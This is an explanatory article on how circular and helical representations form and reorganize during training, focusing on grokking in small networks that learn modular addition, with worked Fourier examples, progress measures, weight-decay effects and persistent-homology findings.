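# How geometric representations form and reorganize during neural network training

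## What it means for a representation to have a shape, and how its formation is tracked

A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the right ones. Between input and output, each layer computes its own list of numbers, and researchers often find that the lists for related inputs form an orderly arrangement. For example, the months of the year or the whole numbers may lie on a circle. Most work on this geometry describes networks after training, but some follows a single network through training to see how the arrangement forms.

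### Vectors, directions and shapes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers). Later layers change that vector, and the vector for an input at a given layer is the input's representation there. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 112 + 3 = 2. Each of the 113 numbers had an embedding with 128 entries, so we can picture the embeddings as 113 points in a 128-dimensional space and study how they are arranged.

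The simplest shape is a feature direction, a single direction in the space along which one property of the input varies. Much research on language models has started from the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a line. The second is that the model's state at any moment is a sum of a few of these features, drawn from a very large set. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly.

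Engels and colleagues disputed the claim about lines, and the months of the year illustrate their objection. Month m, numbered from 1 to 12, can be represented by the point (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)) on a circle of radius 1. January is then at 30 degrees and December at 360, so they are 30 degrees apart, just like June and July. This matches the calendar, whereas a straight line would put December and January furthest apart.

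By a test from Engels and colleagues, the month circle is one two-dimensional feature, not two separate features for the cosine and the sine. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The month circle meets neither condition. A cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, so the parts are not independent, and both are active for most months.

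A representation manifold is a low-dimensional shape, such as this circle, on which the representations of related inputs lie. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) worked out how the angle between two representations can encode the distance between them along the shape, which would tie nearness in the space to relatedness of meaning. "Manifold" has a strict mathematical definition, and whether real representations meet it is an open problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the name is partly convention "and partly hope".

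The month circle has two common variations. The first changes the frequency, which is the number of turns around the circle as the number runs once through its range. At frequency 1, each month is a step of 30 degrees. At frequency 5, each step is 150 degrees, so the twelve months still have distinct positions, but January and February are far apart. At frequency 2, January and July fall on the same point. With a prime number of points, such as 113, no two points coincide at any frequency from 1 to 112. The second variation adds a third axis that grows with the number, for instance (cos(2πn/12), sin(2πn/12), n/12). This turns the circle into a helix, like a coiled spring. Months 2 and 14 have the same position around the circle but differ in height by one unit.

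### Tools for finding a shape

We can't plot 128 dimensions directly, but we can plot the few along which the points vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components often reveals a circle, but not always. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave the open language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that stated a clock time and a weekday. The first component varied mostly with the clock time. The ring of weekdays lay in the second and third components, so a plot of the first two would have shown it edge-on.

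When the tokens have a natural order, the discrete Fourier transform over token index is sharper. Write E(n) for the embedding of the number n and P for how many numbers there are. For each frequency k one computes two vectors,

a(k) = Σ E(n) cos(2πkn/P) and b(k) = Σ E(n) sin(2πkn/P),

with the sum running over all n. Their combined length measures how much of a wave with frequency k the embeddings contain. The plain month circle has all of its length at k = 1. A helix has a peak there too, plus a smear over other frequencies, because a steady climb is not a wave. The transform can also separate several circles that lie on top of each other in a PCA plot.

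A linear probe instead tests whether a property can be read off the representation with a weighted sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used pairs of these probes to look for circles. From the representation h of a prompt containing the problem a + b, they fitted one probe w·h + c to sin(2π(a+b)/T) and a second to the cosine of the same angle, where the period T is the amount by which a + b must grow for one full turn. If both fits succeed, the two outputs trace a circle.

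Probes succeed too easily when there are few points relative to the number of dimensions. In a 128-dimensional space, a weighted sum plus a constant has 129 free values, enough to fit any labels to 113 points in general position. A probe fitted to all the embeddings in the modulo-113 network could therefore "find" a circle before training began. Its success is evidence of a circle only if it also predicts correctly for numbers left out of the fit.

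Ablation tests whether a network uses part of a representation by removing that part and checking whether the output gets worse. Patching, a related method, replaces the part with its counterpart from another input and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that approximates each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It turns a representation x into a list of coefficients f, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f, and minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), in the notation of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). The first term measures reconstruction error, S(f) grows with the number or size of the active coefficients, and λ sets the weight of S(f) relative to the error. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to name a concept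 in advance.

To follow a shape through time, researchers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at chosen points in training, and repeat a measurement on each. Some of these measurements are progress measures, which change gradually before a sudden change in performance and are tied to its cause. They often depend on knowing the final solution. Nanda and colleagues, for example, identified the important frequencies in the finished network and then measured how well each earlier checkpoint did with only those. The resulting curve shows when the eventual solution formed, but gives little information about rival solutions that disappeared during training. Comparing autoencoder features across checkpoints is also difficult because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, several different dictionaries can describe the same curved shape equally well. Two training runs of an autoencoder may therefore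 yield different features from the same geometry, so the features can differ between two checkpoints even if the network itself has not changed much.

### Grokking

Several of the best-documented histories come from networks that grok, meaning that they generalize to unseen examples long after fitting their training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) report finding this at OpenAI while training small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about order or size only from the equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run that seemed to have only memorized its data. The network later began, suddenly, to answer unseen questions correctly, and automatic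 tests alerted the rest of the team.

The published example is division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little sign of generalization until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up.

Power and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, in which the numbers formed a loop. Neighbours on the loop differed by 8 rather than 1. A circle of frequency 12 would look like this for numbers modulo 97, because adding 8 makes 96/97 of a turn and ends next to the starting point. The loop was clearer in networks trained with weight decay, which continually pulls all weights towards zero.

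The delay makes the order of events easier to study because it spreads changes that would otherwise happen nearly at once over many thousands of steps. Nanda and colleagues could divide their runs into memorization, formation of the general solution, and cleanup, when the weights that store individual examples disappear. The delay does not always occur, however. Power and colleagues saw the two accuracy curves move together when the training set was larger, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

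### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on these histories often report that a network became sparser, and they do not all mean the same thing.

A weight matrix or representation is Fourier-sparse when it is concentrated on a few frequencies. In the trained network that Nanda and colleagues studied, only 6 of 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength in the embeddings. They tracked sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is near 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few account for nearly all the strength.

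Dictionary sparsity means that a single input's representation can be described with a few directions from a large dictionary, regardless of the directions other inputs need.

The third meaning counts parts of the network, either neurons or nonzero weights. Feucht and colleagues traced the additions that Llama-3.1-8B performs to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's main block. The mechanism is therefore very sparse in neurons, but it is less sparse in frequencies because different groups of those neurons serve different periods.

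The month circle can be sparse in one of these senses and dense in another. It is as sparse as possible in the Fourier sense, because it has a single frequency. But if its plane is tilted relative to the neuron axes, as a plane in general position is, every month activates nearly every neuron. In the dictionary sense, sparsity depends on the dictionary's size. Two directions, cosine and sine, describe the whole circle, but both are active for eight of the twelve months, so the code is dense. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle and found that each feature came to cover its own arc, which is known as tiling. The larger dictionaries did slightly better on the combined loss. If the loss penalizes the summed size of the coefficients, extra directions can reduce that penalty. With four directions at right angles, a point halfway between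 two of them has a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, whereas a direction pointing straight at it would lower the penalty to 1. The same circle may therefore appear as one two-dimensional object or as 24 specialized features, of which only a few are active at a time.

Each month could instead have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Dictionary sparsity would then be at its maximum, because only one of the twelve directions is active for each month. Fourier sparsity would be at its minimum, because a spike at a single month contains every frequency in equal measure. A network that moved from this arrangement to the circle would gain Fourier sparsity and lose dictionary sparsity.

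### Visible, readable, used

It is similarly ambiguous to say that a shape has "appeared". It may mean that the shape accounts for enough of the variance to show up in PCA or the Fourier transform. It may mean that a probe can read the property on new examples, which can happen while the shape is still too faint to see in a plot. Or it may mean that the network's output depends on the shape, which only an ablation or similar intervention can show. These criteria differed even in the tidy modulo-113 network, where the later layers made significant use of only five of the six frequencies in the embeddings.

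Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Probes recovered a circle of months at the word "August" across layers. Their interventions suggest that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and that later layers convert 14 into February, rather than the model rotating the month circle by six steps. The addition uses circles whose periods suit decimal numbers, including 2, 5 and 10. When they patched the internal result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never a month. At the position where the answer forms, probes found no reliable month circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

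Engels and colleagues had concluded from their own interventions, on Mistral 7B and the closely related Llama 3 8B, that the circles are the units these models use to compute such answers. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If later layers use August's position on the circle to identify the month, then moving that position will change the answer even if the addition happens in decimal. In that case, a claim that the network uses the circle needs to specify at which layer and for what purpose.

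A model may not use every part of the shape that researchers fit to its representations. The seven weekdays give only seven points, and researchers add the curve between them. Bhalla and colleagues moved representations smoothly from one weekday to the next and saw the output probabilities change smoothly as well, which suggests a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer where one intervenes. At layer 28, near the output, the response was fairly smooth. At layer 2, it changed little around each weekday and rapidly in between. They also tested whether positions between weekdays encode the hour. Stating an hour moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the representation along the ring by up to half the distance between neighbouring days changed the predicted hour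 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. This is good evidence for seven separate states, but weekdays are themselves discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to later work.

### Two possible orders

Quite different training histories could produce the same arrangement, so the finished model alone doesn't show how a representation formed. For example, if a ring works like seven separate states, we can't tell from the finished model whether the states formed before the ring.

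On one account, a network first builds a smooth, low-dimensional shape and then makes it sparse. In early checkpoints, neighbours would be close together and a few components would account for most of the variance. The representation would concentrate on a few frequencies, dictionary directions or neurons later. The cleanup phase in modular addition at least partly fits this account, because Nanda and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient of the frequencies rose sharply only during that phase.

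In the rival account, each month or number first gets its own direction, roughly as far from its neighbours as from everything else, and these directions only later move into an order that forms a curve. Early checkpoints would show many components of similar size, and the distances between months would not reflect calendar order, even if a dictionary already described every month with a single feature.

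## Circles in a transformer that learns modular addition

The modulo-113 network is a good first test of the two accounts because Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds, then traced that method back through the checkpoints. Sparsity here means Fourier sparsity.

The network read three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and was trained to output (a + b) mod 113 at the equals sign. It had a single transformer layer, made up of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, in amounts that depend on the tokens, and this network had four attention heads working in parallel. The MLP had 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network uses the neurons' outputs to compute a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, then converts the logits into probabilities. Training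 reduces the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Equal probabilities for all answers would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7.

Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, roughly 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They used the optimizer AdamW for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each epoch was a single update on the whole training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

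### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues call the network's method Fourier multiplication. On the circle with frequency k, each step is an angle of w = 2πk/113. The embedding places a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)). Adding their angles gives the angle for a + b modulo 113, because 113 steps always end at the starting point.

The network has only the cosines and sines, not the angles, so its attention and MLP layers combine them through the angle-addition identities:

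cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compare this position with that of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is a weighted sum. Its value is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results.

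Take addition modulo 5 with a = 3 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 each step is 72 degrees, which puts 3 at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
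|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the nearest wrong answers score 0.31 against 1. With both frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5 against 2.

A second frequency matters far more modulo 113, where 113 points crowd a single circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost one full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

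Although the network is made of weighted sums, it can multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb) because attention scales the information it copies by a weight that depends on the tokens. Each head's attention weight on a was close to 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Two of the heads applied such weights to embedding components of the same frequency, which produced the required products. The other two had nearly opposite attention patterns that added up to a constant, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that these heads mainly amplified the embeddings.

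### Evidence for five key frequencies

The later layers used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues examined the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the logits and found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, account for nearly all of it. Subtracting them left less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' outputs. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in all the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's output.

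The ablations are stronger evidence than the periodic weights, which could be a by-product that the network does not rely on. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, which is tiny in absolute terms but suggests that the remainder was noise. The most telling result is that deleting the ten directions from the neurons' outputs raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability.

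Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between runs.

### Four measures, three phases

To track the method through training, Nanda and colleagues turned two of these ablations into progress measures. Both begin with a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits, which rewrites them as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. This estimates how well the network would perform using only the circles.

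The excluded loss is the reverse. They deleted the key-frequency terms, kept the rest and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should remove answers that come from the circles but preserve memorized ones, which have no particular periodic pattern and so should be spread thinly over all 12,769 terms.

They also computed the Gini coefficient of the Fourier norms (the strength of each frequency) for the embedding matrix and the neuron-to-logit matrix. The coefficient would be 1 − 5/56 = 0.91 if five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were zero. The fourth measure was the sum of squared weights, which weight decay pushes down.

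During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together because the network was fitting its training pairs without the five frequencies. Test loss and restricted loss stayed high, and the Gini coefficient stayed fairly flat.

Circuit formation lasted until epoch 9,400. A circuit here is a set of weights that together carry out one computation. Training loss and test loss were flat for these 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rose, which shows that the network increasingly depended on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorized. Restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights declined smoothly.

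Cleanup followed and lasted until epoch 14,000. Test loss suddenly dropped, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the Gini coefficients rose steeply. Restricted loss continued to fall while excluded loss levelled off. The four other runs went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400 but reached cleanup at different times.

The circles therefore worked before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues checked this with accuracy as well as loss, and found that before the jump, a network restricted to its five frequencies did better than the intact one. The network could already generalize, but its memorized answers interfered with the circles' output on unseen pairs. Fourier sparsity rose sharply only during cleanup, when this interference disappeared.

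This order favours the account in which the shape comes first and sparsity later, with two reservations. First, the network's initial solution was a collection of memorized answers rather than a smooth shape, and the circles developed alongside it. Second, much of the late rise in the Gini coefficient comes from the loss of weights that were never part of the circles. Some of the rise may still come from changes in the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the sharp drop in test loss to weight decay refining each neuron towards a single frequency, which would mean that the periodic part of the network also changes.

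### Why weight decay removes the memorized answers

In its usual form, AdamW with these settings multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each update, in addition to the step that reduces the loss. A weight that had stopped helping to reduce the loss would shrink by half in about 700 updates and by 99 percent over the 4,600 updates of cleanup. Early in training, the memorizing weights survive because the training loss rises whenever they shrink, and the next updates restore them. Once the circles also produce correct answers for the training pairs, the loss depends less on the memorized answers, and the updates no longer offset the decay.

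*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the circles win out over the memorized answers because they are more efficient, meaning that they produce equally large logits from smaller weights. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so training always pushes toward larger logits, while weight decay always pushes toward smaller weights. Suppose the circles need summed squared weights of 25 to give the right answer's logit a certain lead over the others, and memorization needs 64 for the same lead. Relying more on the circles and less on memorization then lowers the weight-decay penalty without raising the training loss.

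Varma and colleagues argue that efficiency alone does not produce a delay, and that the general solution must also be slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training examples. Training adjusted how strongly each table contributed. The simulation grokked when the correct table was efficient but slow to strengthen. When the correct table was less efficient than the memorizing table, test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough for grokking, but it does not show that a real network contains two such separable parts.

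The theory also predicts a critical training set size, below which memorization is more efficient than the general solution. This is because each additional example makes memorization less efficient, while the general solution already covers it. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalize if training continued on a much smaller dataset. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found networks whose test accuracy improved late and only partially, for example to 83 percent.

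The experiments by Nanda and colleagues mostly fit. Their networks did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs, and generalized immediately when trained on 60 percent or more. Power and colleagues had also found that networks need more training to generalize from smaller datasets.

According to Varma and colleagues, the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which should affect only matters such as the speed of the transition. This is hard to reconcile with a result from Nanda and colleagues, who trained on addition modulo 53 and got generalization with a weight decay of 5 but not with 1. They suggest that memorizing so few pairs incurs little weight-decay penalty, so the general solution is preferable only when decay is strong. It is also possible that the runs with weaker decay ended too soon.

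Without weight decay or other regularization, the transformer did not grok. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circles never formed. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, also led to grokking, in all three runs at each of two dropout rates, 0.2 and 0.5. The dropout networks reached test accuracy of at least about 99.6 percent, but their embeddings were not Fourier-sparse. Their Gini coefficients were between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the varied networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay. Whether these networks developed Fourier-sparse embeddings thus depended on how they were regularized, and a network can learn modular addition without them.

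Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values never led to grokking. This penalty favours a network with few nonzero weights. Nanda and colleagues speculate that such sparsity works against Fourier sparsity, because a circle needs many neurons to share the computation.

### Isolating the neurons that memorize

In ordinary modular addition, a network gives the same answers on the training pairs whether it memorizes or computes them, so it takes a Fourier transform to tell which it is doing. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the answers differ by giving some training pairs wrong labels, which a network can produce only by memorizing them.

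The main network was an MLP with 500 hidden neurons, trained on half of all pairs modulo 97 without weight decay or other explicit regularization. Of the training pairs, 35 percent had random labels. The network learned both the rule and the random labels, with accuracy close to 100 percent on the training and test sets.

Doshi and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's weights are on a few frequencies. They used the inverse participation ratio, Σ|û(k)|⁴ / (Σ|û(k)|²)², where û(k) is the strength of frequency k in the weights. It equals 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. The neurons fell into two groups, one with periodic weights and one without.

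Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell steadily while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most periodic ones, test accuracy fell and the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. This is stronger evidence for a separate memorizing part than the excluded loss, because they identified particular neurons and removed them.

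Weight decay had the effect that the cleanup explanation predicts. With a decay of 5, the network reproduced only some of the wrong labels. With 15, it reproduced almost none and gave the true sums for those pairs instead, so training accuracy settled near 65 percent while test accuracy was 100 percent. The non-periodic neurons had almost disappeared. These networks first reached high accuracy on both sets, then dropped the memorized exceptions, and training accuracy fell suddenly. Cleanup can therefore be seen in the network's accuracy, without a Fourier transform. One-layer transformers also moved towards periodic neurons as weight decay increased.

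Doshi and colleagues describe weight decay as converting memorizing neurons into periodic ones, so "removal" is a slightly misleading word for this process. The network had 500 neurons throughout. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, instead suppressed the wrong labels by turning down the outputs of the non-periodic neurons, which remained in the network.

These experiments support the claim that weight decay removes memorized answers, but not the broader claim that circles need weight decay to form, because the unregularized MLP also developed periodic neurons. By contrast, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), an analysis of two-layer networks, concludes that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming Fourier structure, which agrees with the transformer that never grokked without it. The MLP of Doshi and colleagues squared its neurons' inputs and minimized squared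 error instead of cross-entropy, so whether circles need weight decay probably depends on the network and the loss.

Too much weight decay also destroys the circles. At a decay of 20, the MLP generalized perfectly, then fell to chance on both sets as its weights shrank towards zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar range of outcomes for an MLP that adds modulo 23. The paper's example network only memorized at a decay of about 0.00003, grokked at 0.00012, and at 0.0012 reached 95 percent training accuracy before collapsing to 20 percent. The learning rates of these runs also differed, so weight decay alone may not explain the different outcomes.

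Another experiment suggests that the periodic solution may begin to form even earlier than the three phases imply. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained MLPs with 256 neurons on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 97, and some of the labels were again wrong. When 30 percent of the labels were wrong, the trained networks scored only 0.40 percent on held-out pairs. Swaroop then measured each neuron's dominant frequency and phase (the wave's starting angle) and replaced its weights with perfect waves of that frequency and phase. Accuracy rose to 95.8 percent. Swaroop also reports substantial accuracy when the same replacement was made in checkpoints saved when training accuracy first reached 99 percent, long before grokking.

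The procedure supplies much of the solution, since it imposes the right kind of wave, at equal strength, on every neuron. It therefore shows that the weights contained usable frequencies and phases, but not that the network was using them. This is compatible with the memorization phase that Nanda and colleagues describe, in which the key frequencies did not yet contribute to the network's answers on the training data.

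### Measures that do not require the finished network

Because restricted and excluded loss depend on the final frequencies, nobody could have plotted these curves while the modulo-113 network was still training.

As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues suggest deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computing the excluded loss each time and taking the largest. This requires no knowledge of the outcome, and they report that the curves look broadly similar, so the rise in excluded loss is not an artefact of hindsight. The method still assumes that the solution consists of waves. They also concede that none of their measures predicts when the jump will come.

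Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, proposed two measures that use only the weights at the current checkpoint. Fourier Frequency Density measures how many frequencies are strong, as the share of cosine and sine components whose norm exceeds half that of the largest component of the same kind. Modulo 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies, so a network with five strong circles would have a density of 5/48, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio is the smaller of the cosine and sine norms at each frequency divided by the larger, averaged over all frequencies. The ratio is 1 for a round circle, which needs both components in equal strength, and falls to 0 if the sine component vanishes and the circle flattens into a line.

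Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97. For addition, the density of the embeddings fell during training while the ratio stayed high, as expected if the embeddings form a few round circles. For multiplication, the density stayed high because all frequencies remained strong, while the ratio fell. For ab + b, both measures fell.

This adds a way to compare tasks whose algorithm nobody has worked out. It does not replace restricted loss as an early warning, because the turning point in the relevant measure came at nearly the same time as test accuracy levelled off. For addition, this timing agrees with the late rise in the Gini coefficient. A high ratio is not by itself a sign of circles, since random embeddings also have cosine and sine components of similar size, and a peak in the Fourier spectrum does not guarantee structure that a network can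 use.

The multiplication result also points to a limitation of the Fourier transform over token index, which takes the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication modulo a prime has a different circular order. Modulo 5, for example, repeated doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again. If a network arranged the numbers in a circle this way, the transform would spread that circle over many frequencies, and the density would never become low.

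Persistent homology avoids this problem because it uses only the distances between points. It gradually raises a distance threshold, connecting all pairs of points closer than the threshold and filling in every triangle whose three sides are connected. A loop forms when connections close around a hole and disappears when triangles fill the hole. Its persistence is the difference between the thresholds at which it forms and disappears. Twelve months evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 would form a loop at a threshold of 0.52 and lose it at 1.73, a persistence of 1.21. A shapeless cloud has many loops, but they all disappear soon after they form.

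Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, applied persistent homology to the embeddings of two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 197. The persistence of the longest-lived loop stayed at about 0.08 during memorization and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized. The same rise occurred modulo 113 and 149, and in an MLP. They also estimated the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the representations spread out around a typical point. In the second layer it climbed to between 20 and 25 during memorization and then dropped to about 5. The compact state therefore followed a high-dimensional, unstructured one, which does not fit a simple account in which the network starts out low-dimensional.

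In control runs with up to 10 percent of the training labels shuffled, the transformer still grokked and the loop still appeared. With 20 percent or more shuffled, it memorized the training set without generalizing within 60,000 steps, and the link between test accuracy and the loop largely disappeared. This rules out long training alone as the cause of the loop. Showing that the network computes with the loop would still take an ablation, and the frequencies present can't be determined from a single persistence value.

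In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the corresponding changes in topology, and Tang and colleagues infer that the network finds a working solution first and reorganizes its geometry afterwards. In the MLP there was almost no lag. The transformer's lag seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, but the circles could well have been working before persistent homology could detect them, because a loop stands out in that method only when the scatter around it is small compared with its radius. The lag would then reflect the time that cleanup takes to reduce the scatter.

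In a representative run of their transformer, Tang and colleagues found that accuracy with only the dominant frequencies closely tracked ordinary test accuracy. In the modulo-113 network, by contrast, the circles worked long before test accuracy rose. The length of this delay may therefore depend on the architecture and the training settings, including the weight decay, which was 0.1 in Tang and colleagues' transformer and 1 in the modulo-113 network.

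## How a network settles on a few circles out of many

Training starts from random embeddings, and the Fourier transform of a random matrix has some strength at every frequency. A network that adds modulo 113 therefore begins with 56 circles added together. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed ended up using five of them. Their other runs ended with different sets, so the task alone does not determine which circles remain.

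Sparsity again means Fourier sparsity, but here it can also describe a single neuron, which is sparse if its weights follow one wave. A network can have sparse neurons without a sparse embedding matrix, because different neurons can follow different waves.

### Which circles survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked every circle through training in networks that add modulo 59. Each number had a 128-dimensional embedding. An MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons took the embeddings of the two numbers as input and output their sum. Weight decay was 0.5. They measured the size of the circle with frequency k by its signal, ‖a(k)‖² + ‖b(k)‖², where a(k) and b(k) are the cosine and sine vectors of the Fourier transform.

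There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59. The embeddings start as standard normal random values, so the average signal is 59 × 128 = 7,552, and a typical frequency deviates from this average by only about 9 percent. By the end of training, three to five frequencies have a large signal and the rest have almost none. The numbers form a clear circle in the plane of each high-signal frequency and collapse towards the centre in the other planes.

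To test whether the starting signal predicts survival, Ding and colleagues took ten starting embeddings and trained each one 50 times, with new MLP weights and a new data split every time. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85, but the largest circle did not always survive. In a more direct test, they strengthened or weakened a single frequency before training and left the others alone. It survived nearly every time when it was much stronger than the rest, and rarely when it was much weaker.

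The second predictor was the change in signal over the first four steps. Every signal shrank because of weight decay, but the eventual survivors tended to shrink less. A linear classifier that used both predictors separated surviving from dead frequencies with 83.8 percent accuracy. With three to five survivors out of 29, however, labeling every frequency dead would be right 83 to 90 percent of the time, so the result is informative only if the test included similar numbers of surviving and dead frequencies. Initial roundness did not clearly predict survival.

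More circles survived when the embeddings had more dimensions or the modulus was larger, and fewer survived under stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize.

The surviving circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network could not add. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it fell almost to zero. They then removed circles before training. When they kept only the frequency that had been strongest at the end of an earlier run, other frequencies grew back from zero and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest, the network used only those and reached a loss of about 0.0000001. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies, the network finished with at least three circles.

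Ding and colleagues compare the circles to species that share limited resources, so they first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These include a term for every pair of signals. They fitted the measured rates of change closely, but the trajectories computed from them soon became unstable. A simpler linear model worked better:

dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the signals of all the frequencies. A positive entry in the matrix A means one circle tends to grow when another is strong, and a negative entry means it tends to shrink. Ding and colleagues fitted the model to only the first 1,000 steps, because after that the loss hardly changes the embeddings and weight decay has the larger effect. When they forced most entries of A to zero, the model still tracked the signals reasonably well, and the remaining entries included both positive and negative values.

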